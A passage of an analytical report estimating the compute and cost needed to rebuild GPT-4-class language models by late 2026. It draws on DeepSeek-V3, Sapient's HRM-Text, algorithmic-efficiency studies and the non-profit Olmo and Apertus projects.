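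A somewhat larger budget still buys a small model. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a training run on RTX 5090 gaming cards, budgeted at $5,090 and meant to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The run took about 22,500 card-hours, or two and a half years on one card and two weeks on 67.

### Why GPT-4's price need not follow GPT-2's

Tom's Hardware puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million. If that cost fell by a factor of 2.5 each year from March 2023, it would be about $4 million in October 2026 and $1,000 in late 2035. However, the cost of training GPT-2 fell under conditions that a GPT-4-class project wouldn't have.

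The main advantage of working at GPT-2's scale is that test runs cost almost nothing. For the $43,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, somebody could now run the record recipe more than a thousand times, so contestants can try every idea at full size. A group aiming at GPT-4's level has to test its ideas on small models and hope that the results carry over. Even at GPT-2's scale, Karpathy found that settings he had tuned on smaller models did not transfer. Such failures cost larger projects more. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, about training one of the company's own small models, describes promising small experiments that failed at scale and a run that the team restarted after a trillion tokens, 15 times as much text as Vergnes used in total.

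A run on one machine also needs no cluster engineering. Its eight chips exchange data quickly and seldom fail within two hours, and if one does, the owner can restart the run. Meta's OPT-175B run, which used about a thousand chips, suffered hardware faults, and a GPT-4-sized run that has to finish in two months needs ten times as many chips.

Text is also easier to find for a small model. Minder's model used 7.35 billion tokens, so a rebuilder can use only the best pages of the public web. A model that needs trillions of tokens must include poorer text, so careful selection saves less. GPT-2 had no post-training, so its rebuilders can skip a stage that rebuilding GPT-4 would require.

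It may also be easier to reduce the computation needed for a low level of ability than for a high one, but the evidence is mixed. METR warns that tricks that only work on small models probably won't help with large ones. But Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that came out of the speedrun, has since been used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR also cites research which found that the largest reductions in computation come from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. If so, the computation needed to reach GPT-4's level could fall faster than that needed for GPT-2's, even while the rest of the project stays expensive.

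### Sapient's 1,500-dollar model

In 2026 the Indian Express reported that Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, claimed to have built a "frontier-level" model, HRM-Text, for roughly $1,500. The price is credible. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained for 46 hours on 16 H100s, which costs $1,472 at $2 per chip-hour. But the paper gives the training compute as 1e21 FLOP, about two thirds of Vergnes's run and 1/21,000 of the estimate for GPT-4.

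Unlike an ordinary language model, HRM-Text passes each token through the same blocks of parameters repeatedly, so a small model does about four times the usual computation per token. Instead of ordinary web text, Sapient trained it only on pairs of instructions and responses containing 40 billion different tokens, and corrected it only for errors in the responses.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on eight benchmarks. OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4's scores on six of them. GPT-4's MATH score is the aggregator's figure from the first section.

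| Benchmark | What it tests | HRM-Text | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | school and professional subjects | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| ARC-C | school science | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the likely continuation of a text | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.2 | not reported |
| DROP | questions about a passage that need some arithmetic | 82.2 | 80.9 |
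| GSM8K | school maths problems | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 56.2 | 42.5 |

HRM-Text is ahead on MATH, level on DROP, and far behind on the tests that depend most on general knowledge and common sense. The training data explain much of this pattern. They include several large collections of worked maths problems, many with solutions written by much larger models, so Sapient was partly distilling those models without having to pay for training them. Another source, FLAN, gathers practice questions from many standard benchmarks, including DROP and BoolQ.

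Wang and colleagues also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training text. They found a statistically significant benefit from leakage only on DROP, and only in one of two versions of the check. Even there the model scored 81.1 on questions with no overlap, so leakage can't account for the result. But nearly a third of the DROP questions overlapped with the training text in at least 80% of their tokens, and a search for matching strings of tokens misses reworded questions.

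The unusual design seems to matter less than the data and the training objective. With the same data and about the same compute, an ordinary one-billion-parameter model scored 35.4 on MATH. Its score rose to 48.4, above GPT-4's, when Sapient trained it to predict only the responses and let it process each instruction as a whole. The new design added another eight points. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a critique of an earlier Sapient model for logic puzzles, found that one of the design's two main modules contributed little to that model, though this may not hold for the language model.

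None of the eight benchmarks covers programming, graduate-level science, long documents or open conversation, all of which people used GPT-4 for. Wang and colleagues write that broad factual knowledge still depends more on a model's size and the range of its data. They have not shown that their savings continue beyond one billion parameters. Guan Wang, Sapient's chief executive, said HRM-Text was "not yet a plug-and-play ChatGPT replacement". HRM-Text would need good results on much broader tests to count as GPT-4-class, and its score of 60.7 on MMLU makes those unlikely.

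## How much computation GPT-4's level takes now: DeepSeek-V3 and the efficiency estimates

HRM-Text, trained with 1e21 FLOP, scored well on maths but had weak general knowledge, so a model with GPT-4's range of abilities presumably needs considerably more computation. It probably still needs much less than the 2.1e25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used. The best-documented example of this reduction is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with its weights and a detailed account of its training. DeepSeek had a large cluster and an experienced team, so its record is much better evidence of what the method needs than of what a university or volunteer group could do with it.

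### What DeepSeek-V3 took

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia built for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The compute formula gives

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

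which is between a sixth and a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. The result was a stronger model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU and 59.1 on GPQA, against GPT-4's 86.4 and about 36, and it is seven points ahead on Epoch's index. The size of the saving is much less certain than the quality of the model, because it depends on Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4. If OpenAI really used only a tenth of that, DeepSeek used more.

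| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster. It went much more smoothly than Meta's OPT-175B run, and the team never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

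The $5.6 million often quoted as the price of the model is only part of what it cost. DeepSeek warns that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on the design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, because it is just the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent. Some of the trials were large. To test one technique, the team trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens each, over three times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. If the whole project took two to five times the compute of the final run, the range Cottier used for GPT-3, renting the chips would cost $11 million to $28 million. The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in post-training. Using those outputs is one reason post-training needed only 5,000 chip-hours.

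### Where the savings came from

Some of the techniques usually credited for DeepSeek-V3's low cost make operations faster or make the finished model cheaper to run, but don't reduce the number of operations.

The mixture-of-experts design reduces the FLOP count. In most layers, a small calculation scores how well each expert suits the current token, and the software runs only the eight best-scoring experts plus a shared one that handles every token. With all 671 billion parameters active, the same text would have needed 6e25 FLOP, 18 times DeepSeek-V3's count and almost three times the estimate for GPT-4. The true saving is less than 18-fold, because a model that used every parameter for every token would be better than DeepSeek-V3 at the same total size. Unconfirmed reports describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts too. If they are right, the design explains only part of the gap between the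 two models, through DeepSeek's smaller and more numerous experts.

The design is hard to train well. If the scoring keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small positive or negative number to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, it lowered that number if the expert had received too many tokens and raised it if the expert had received too few. The experts also sit on different chips, so the cluster has to send tokens between chips constantly, and this traffic took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own scheduling software to do both at once, and limited each token to experts on four servers. A group that copied the architecture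 without this engineering would still get the low FLOP count, but training would take much longer.

DeepSeek-V3 saves memory by using a compressed form of attention, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. To process new tokens quickly, a model usually stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token. DeepSeek-V3 stores a single shorter set from which it can reconstruct both. This helps mainly when people use the model, because a chip can then handle longer texts or more users. It helps only a little in training, so a group concerned only with training cost could leave it out.

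Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones takes the same number of operations, but in theory each runs twice as fast. However, 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force the software to round all the others crudely. DeepSeek limited this effect by scaling the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the model and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights, so that an outlier affects rounding only within its own group. It also kept sensitive parts of the model at higher precision and moved running totals to more precise storage at short intervals. In the two trials mentioned above, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in ordinary 16-bit training.

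The run's actual speed was less impressive. Dividing 3.3e24 FLOP by the pretraining chip-hours gives 3.4e14 operations per second per chip, about 34% of an H100's 16-bit peak and around 17% of its doubled 8-bit peak. The 40% utilisation assumed earlier for 16-bit training is therefore no worse than what DeepSeek achieved with a lot of custom software, and a non-corporate group that skips 8-bit training might lose little.

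Better data also saves computation, by increasing how much the model learns from each operation. Training on a page of spam takes as much computation as training on a page of a textbook. DeepSeek describes its 14.8 trillion tokens as high-quality and diverse, but it has not published them, and a rebuilder cannot copy the selection from a technical report. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, which helps it learn slightly more from the same text. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the saving came from data, though there are general reasons, discussed below, to suspect it was a lot.

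### How fast the requirement falls

DeepSeek-V3 is only one model, and it is nearly two years old. Using it to estimate the compute needed in late 2026 requires knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute, is rising. Several groups have tried to measure this rate, and their central estimates range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

The figure that most later work starts from is about 3 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of newspaper articles. They started from the Chinchilla formula for the loss and added a term for time. In simplified form, it is

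loss = A ÷ N^α × e^(−at) + B ÷ D^β × e^(−bt)

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the date in years. A and B vary by test set, and α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The new quantities are a and b. If a is positive, a model of a given size does better in later years, as though it had more parameters than it has, and b does the same for text. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add up to a growth rate for compute. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and kept one that predicted held-out models well. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is 2.7 times a year, which people round to 3.

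That study covers pretraining only and ends in the year GPT-4 appeared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead, with the method that became the Epoch Capabilities Index. Once each model has a capability value, they treat it as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data. They estimated k from families of models in which the compute varies and the methods stay about the same, and then worked out b for everybody else. Its growth over time corresponds to 6 times less compute a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The range is so wide because k rests on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

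A more direct method is to pick a level of ability and find the least training compute any model had needed to reach it by each date. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and for each level fitted a line through the models that set a new record for least compute. On the median line, the compute required falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most gives about 60-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this method in an appendix, got a median of about 10-fold and a spread from 2 to 400, and decided that it was too unreliable for their main result.

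Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old designs with and without particular improvements and measured the difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* recounts that the transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here, had an advantage over an older type of network that grew with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 1e15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3e16. Extended to 1e23 FLOP, the experimental results come to an efficiency gain of about 2.2 times a year between 2012 and 2023. Almost all of the gain came from the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, both of which help large runs more than small ones. All the other changes together improved efficiency about 2.6-fold over the eleven years.

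If this is right, the historical rate is a poor guide for rebuilding GPT-4. OpenAI already had the transformer, and may have had the Chinchilla result in time, so a rebuilder cannot gain from either again. But the evidence is thin, because the largest experiments used 1e18 FLOP and applying their results at 1e23 FLOP means extrapolating the trend by a factor of 100,000. A University of Chicago team reached a compatible conclusion from past papers, reporting in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, non-corporate groups could make few such discoveries themselves and would depend on those published by organisations with big clusters.

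The latest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools earlier ones to get 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wanted to know how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run, so he gave half the weight to a study of falling prices for using models. He split the other half equally between the 2024 language-model study, a similar one on image recognition, and Gundlach and colleagues' small remainder of 2.6-fold over eleven years. For a rebuilder, that remainder makes the pooled estimate too low, because it leaves out the gains that matter in a large run. The pool also doesn't include MIRI's catch-up figures.

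The last column of the table applies each rate to GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP for the three and a half years since its release.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range | FLOP for GPT-4's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | loss, in retrained old designs | 2.2 | none given | 1.3e24 |
| Tadepalli | a pool, half of it on running costs | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 8.5e23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss, pretraining only | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.4 | 4.5e23 |
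| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 | 4e22 |
| MIRI, median | cheapest model at each benchmark level | 16 | 2 to 200 | 1.3e21 |
| MIRI, weighted | the same | 60 | 2 to 200 | 1.3e19 |

Some of these results are not credible. If the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level had fallen 60-fold a year since March 2023, it would now be less than the roughly 2e19 FLOP used for Karpathy's $40 copy of GPT-2. At 16-fold a year, it would be about the same as for HRM-Text, which scored only 60.7 on MMLU. This does not refute Scher, who measured different levels over different and mostly shorter periods and never claimed that one rate applied to all of them. But compounding a headline rate from this literature since March 2023 is not a reliable way to estimate the compute needed now.

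### Why the estimates disagree

GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index that Scher used, so his trend line for a score of 20 is the relevant one. On that line, the computation needed fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, a rate well below his headline figures. Leaving out any single record-holding model changes the rate to between about 8-fold and 33-fold a year. At 8.6-fold a year, the computation needed fell about 150-fold over those 28 months, which would put GPT-4's level near 1.4e23 FLOP by mid-2025.

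That figure depends heavily on what the benchmarks cover. The smallest EXAONE 4.0, a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, helps set the line for a score of 25, which is above GPT-4's. A model of that size is very unlikely to know as much as GPT-4, but it can score well on an index that gives much of its weight to maths, code and the use of software tools, which developers in 2025 trained for and developers in 2022 mostly did not. Scher also counted reasoning models at their highest effort, where they write out long chains of steps before answering. They do better partly because they use more computation for each answer, which the training compute doesn't include. Loss, by contrast, measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, which is hard to fake, but it misses everything that post-training adds.

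The studies also measure different things. Some measure how quickly the best developers are improving their methods, and others how quickly followers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier because followers know the goal is attainable, can often read how others got there, and sometimes have only a wasteful first attempt to improve on. Among the models with usable compute estimates, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach a score of 45. (OpenAI's o1 got there earlier, but Scher left it out because he had no good estimate of its compute.) About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by outside estimates, though nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in methods that week.

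Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, objected in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 drove the result, and that a method whose answers ranged from 1.15-fold a year into the quadrillions was not reliable. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew the first objection. The two disagreed less than they had thought. Scher expected the compute needed to match a strong DeepSeek model from September 2025 to fall 20-fold within a year, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold, although Shah thought the benchmarks would overstate the real progress.

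Distillation accounts for another part of the difference. Estimates usually count only the compute used to train the new model, so distillation looks far more efficient than it would if the developer had to train the teacher too. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled, while Scher kept them in because followers do have access to earlier models. Scher has the better argument for the one-lab removal, but a full removal would also eliminate the teachers and whatever part of the measured progress came from them.

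Epoch AI suspects that data, including text written by other models, explains more of the progress than algorithms do. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, the rate an Epoch author considers most likely once post-training is included, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two designs are not different enough to explain that, but developers have also moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and synthetic text, on which they spend billions of dollars. The author gives a range of 2 to 50 around his guess of 10 and says his estimate might be different on another day. One of his earlier papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

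A forum author calculated that OpenAI could now reach GPT-3's level with about 170 times fewer FLOP than in 2020, but called the underlying numbers very uncertain. That would be about 1.8e21 FLOP, slightly more than Vergnes's $998 run used. Over four to six years, a 170-fold saving works out to between 2.4 and 3.6 times a year, close to the lower estimates. But the calculation is for a company with unpublished methods and data. The 170 also includes the roughly threefold Chinchilla saving, which GPT-4 may already have used, so dividing GPT-4's compute by 170 would probably count that saving twice.

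### Chips and the access effect

A dollar also buys more computation each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which makes a given amount of computation 2.5 times cheaper over three and a half years. Over the same period, better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed 47-fold, even at the modest rate of a factor of 3 a year. They would account for about four fifths of the combined saving, measured on a logarithmic scale. Software gains were already larger than hardware gains before language models took off. In image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a 44-fold reduction in compute between 2012 and 2019, when the traditional pace of chip improvement would have given 11-fold.

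Any group with the engineers to apply a published training method can use it on the chips it already has, while better price-performance only helps groups that rent or buy new chips. A university with a cluster of A100s from 2021 doesn't benefit from that improvement until its next purchase.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine hardware and algorithmic efficiency into one relationship. Hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Improving either has two effects. The first, which they call the access effect, is that a fixed level of performance costs less, so more groups can afford it. For example, training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard set of images cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second, the performance effect,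 is that a fixed budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead while everyone else reaches the level those spenders used to have.

Only the access effect matters for rebuilding GPT-4, because the target is fixed at its March 2023 level. If hardware improves 1.3-fold and algorithms 3-fold a year, the price of reaching that level falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. A group that can afford a twentieth of today's price would have to wait a little over two years. Waiting is therefore a serious alternative to raising more money for a group that is far short, as it was for Meta with GPT-3.

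This assumes that everyone gets the improvements, but Pilz and colleagues point out that large developers keep some advances to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate progress that the whole field shares from the advantages of particular companies. It attributes a 7.5-fold saving in compute to shared progress over the period it covers, or 11-fold in a second version of the analysis, much less than most of the rates above would suggest. The second version also finds that a model near the top of the range got 186 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom, after allowing for date and developer. Some of this difference must be noise, and some reflects models built for different purposes. Even so, a group that follows the published methods might not get an average result on its first attempt.

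### A range for late 2026

The most cautious estimate of the compute now needed to reach GPT-4's level is about 3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek used that much in 2024 to train a model better than GPT-4, and it published how it designed and trained the model. The shared savings of 7.5 to 11-fold give a similar estimate, between 1.9e24 and 2.8e24 FLOP. A competent group could still need more if its data are much worse than DeepSeek's.

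Several calculations suggest a figure below the 3.3e24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. The model scored about seven points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index, or about 0.3 units on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues use. They equate 0.3 units with a year of better software or about six times as much compute, so DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with roughly 5.5e23 FLOP. The real margin may be smaller, because the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score reaches as high as DeepSeek-V3's score. Reducing the full 3.3e24 by Tadepalli's slow rate of 2.5-fold a year for the time since DeepSeek-V3 gives about 6e23. Applying the 2024 rate of 3-fold a year to GPT-4's own training compute gives 4.5e23.

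Some actual models have been trained with this little compute. Scher compared two from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about 7.8e23 FLOP to train, a tenth as much, and did better on most tests. The versions without post-training were about equally good, so the saving does not come only from reasoning or from tuning to benchmarks. OpenAI's small downloadable model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, around 3e23 FLOP, and does far better on MMLU. But both companies had private data and stronger models of their own to learn from, so a group relying only on published methods should expect to do worse.

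A reasonable estimate of the computation needed to reach GPT-4's level in late 2026, with published methods, public data and no stronger model as a teacher, is therefore 3e23 to 3e24 FLOP, with 1e24 as a working figure. This range is between a seventieth and a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. Benchmark-based rates suggest that less than 1e23 FLOP could be enough, but those rates rely on distilled models and on tests that small models can pass without GPT-4's breadth of knowledge. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the final run would take about 9 days and $420,000 at the bottom of the range, 29 days and $1.4 million at the working figure, and 87 days and $4.2 million at the top.

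## Non-profit and public laboratories: Olmo and Apertus

Two non-corporate projects have trained models from random weights with roughly the computation now seemingly needed to reach GPT-4's level. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, used about 1.1e24 FLOP for the largest model in its Olmo 3 family, close to the working figure of 1e24. A group of Swiss universities used six times as much that year for a model called Apertus. With help from other developers' models, the Olmo model matched or beat the March 2023 GPT-4 on all four of the yardstick's separate benchmarks, while Apertus fell short on all four.

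### Olmo: 56 days on 1,024 chips

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014. Its Olmo models are fully open, meaning that Ai2 publishes the weights, training text, code, training logs and saved versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 67 authors and marks 30 as core contributors. Most work at Ai2 or the University of Washington.

The previous generation, Olmo 2, came in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports training on up to 6 trillion tokens. The compute formula gives at most 1.2e24 FLOP for training the 32-billion-parameter model, released in March 2025.

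Olmo 3 kept that size and nearly the same design. Ai2 pretrained its largest model on 5.5 trillion tokens. In the next stage, called midtraining, it used 100 billion tokens of better text that contained a lot of maths, code and worked answers. Ai2 ran this stage twice and merged the results into one model. It then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, with many long documents, so that it could handle texts of up to 65,000 tokens.

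| Stage | Time | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.5 days, then 35 days | 512, then 1,024 |
| Midtraining, two runs at once | 1.5 days | 512 each |
| Long documents | 1 day | 1,024 |
| Post-training | 9 days | varied |
| Extra post-training for Olmo 3.1 | 21 days | 224 |

The first four stages took about 56 days on a cluster that Ai2 had set aside for the project. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, and the extra training for Olmo 3.1 adds about $0.2 million.

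The pretraining run reached 41% utilisation when it was working properly. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues give, 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. The run took 977,000, so crashes, restarts and other trouble used up a fifth of the time and brought overall utilisation down to about 30%. The earlier estimate of 29 days for 1e24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s assumed 40% utilisation. At Ai2's overall rate, the same training would take 39 days.

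The 56 days also leave out the work of finding the recipe, which took up much of the time between the two generations. Ai2 developed it on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and its largest routine experiments used 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the final run's compute. Models that small often do no better than guessing on maths and coding tests, so their scores can't show which of two datasets is better. Ai2 used a different measure for such tests:

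bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives to the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

This number falls steadily as a model improves, long before the model starts getting answers right. Ai2 checked the measure on 25 small Olmo 2 models and 70 models from other developers before relying on it. The recipe worked when the team scaled it up quickly to the final model, which is encouraging for any group that can afford only one large run. However, Ai2 had already trained a model of the same size, and a newcomer would lack that experience.

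### Which parts of Olmo came from other models

Ai2 post-trained its main reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three steps. It first trained the model to imitate example solutions with long written-out reasoning, and then to prefer the better of two answers. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems, software graded the attempts, and training made the successful ones more likely.

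Other models generated much of the material for the first two steps, including some of the example solutions. The pairs of answers follow a method called delta learning, which takes the better answer from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, though it presumably needed another model to judge answers to open-ended questions, since a program can't check them.

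Ai2 also released experimental 7-billion-parameter versions, called RL-Zero, that go straight from the base model (the model before post-training) to reinforcement learning. Even these do not show what a group could do without other models, because the midtraining text contained instructions and reasoning examples.

### Apertus: a public supercomputer and a rule about consent

Apertus was a publicly funded academic project by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs the Alps supercomputer. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists a core team of 17, three leads and 70 further contributors. The team trained models of two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each, and released them on 2 September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*). Like Ai2, it published the weights,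 the code, saved versions of the models and the scripts for recreating the training data.

Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips, each of which combines a GPU of the H100's generation with a CPU. Training the larger model took several months on 2,048 and later 4,096 of these chips and used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips if the system were already set up. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, or nearly $18 million at $2 per chip-hour.

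A supercomputer built for many short scientific jobs is awkward to use for a long training run. The centre reserved a large part of Alps for machine learning, with spare machines in case of hardware failures, and allowed jobs of up to 48 hours, each of which queued the next. Its engineers also had to track down a driver fault that slowed the chips unpredictably and a bug in the Linux operating system that crashed whole machines. The team tried training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek had done. This was 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the training error jumped, and the team went back to 16-bit numbers.

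The Apertus team excluded text from websites whose owners had objected to AI crawlers. This is a weaker rule than using only text whose owners allow it, which is how people often describe the training data. Many websites state what automated visitors may copy in a file called robots.txt. The team read these files, as they stood in January 2025, for the million English and million non-English sites that supply the most text. It then deleted everything from sites that barred AI crawlers, including copies that others had made as far back as 2013. If a site had no readable file, its text stayed in. The rule removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text.

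The team also went further by using only permissively licensed code, removing email addresses and bank account numbers from the web text, and excluding post-training data with restrictive licences. To keep the model from memorising pages, the team ignored the prediction error on 2% of the tokens.

Apertus also depended on other developers' models. Five models from Meta and Alibaba generated candidate answers for its post-training, and a rating model built on Meta's Llama scored most of those answers.

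In July 2026 the Swiss group released Apertus 1.5, which handles images and sound, reasons better and accepts up to 262,144 tokens of text, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) found that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that a successor is already training on thousands of chips at Alps and should come out in early 2027. It is meant to be much better at programming and maths while costing about the same to run, which would fit a mixture-of-experts design. The team considered such a design for the first version but did not think it was safe enough to use.

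### Has a non-corporate group matched GPT-4?

If long reasoning before the answer is allowed, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B was a GPT-4-class model when it came out in December 2025, 33 months after GPT-4's release. LLM360, an open-model project led by a university in Abu Dhabi, released a second model, K2-V2, at about the same time.

| | GPT-4 | Olmo 2 32B Instruct | Apertus 70B Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B Instruct |
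|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2023 | March 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 | late 2025 |
| Reasons at length first | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| MMLU | 86.4 | 77.1 | 70.2 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 44.4 | 42.9 | 91.5 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 49.2 | 36.2 | 96.2 | 94.5 |
| GPQA | about 36 | 36.4 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 64.0 |

All the scores except GPT-4's come from Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2, who used a stricter version of HumanEval with more checks on each program. Ai2 was therefore testing its own model, but it also tested K2-V2, a competitor's model whose score it had no reason to inflate.

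As with HRM-Text, high scores on tests like MATH and GPQA are weaker evidence of a GPT-4-class model than the margins suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that scores 83.9 on MATH and 33.8 on GPQA; the model is not GPT-4-class despite these scores. Olmo's score equals GPT-4's on MMLU, the better test of broad knowledge.

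Olmo gets that score partly by reasoning. Before post-training, the same model averages about 77 across the four groups of subjects in MMLU. Reasoning helps the model work out answers and rule out wrong ones, but doesn't seem to give it more facts. On PopQA, a test of little-known facts, Olmo 3.1 Think gets 30.9% right, while the older Olmo 2 gets 37.2%.

Non-corporate models that answer without long reasoning have matched GPT-4 on only some tests. In March 2025, 24 months after GPT-4's release, Olmo 2 was ahead on MATH and level on GPQA, but well behind on MMLU and programming. The Olmo 3 base model closed the programming gap later that year, scoring 65.8 on the original HumanEval. In these tests, no non-corporate model has come near GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4 without long reasoning.

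Olmo 3.1 is probably better than GPT-4 at helping with maths, programming and science questions, though GPT-4 might still be better for quick answers to factual questions. Because Ai2 used text written by other models, its success applies much better to the one-lab and closed-lab removals than to the full removal.

### Why six times the compute bought a weaker model

Apertus used a third of GPT-4's estimated compute and twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. Comparing base models makes it easier to see what went wrong, because it excludes differences in post-training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is a good corporate model to compare with Apertus because it has the same number of parameters and was trained on about the same amount of text.

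| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 32B | 1.2e24 | 76 | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1e24 | 77 | 43.8 | 65.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7e24 | 70 | 17.4 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 6.3e24 | 80 | 40.2 | 57.4 |

The scores again come from Ai2's tests, and the MMLU column is a plain average over the four subject groups. The compute figure for Llama assumes 15 trillion tokens.

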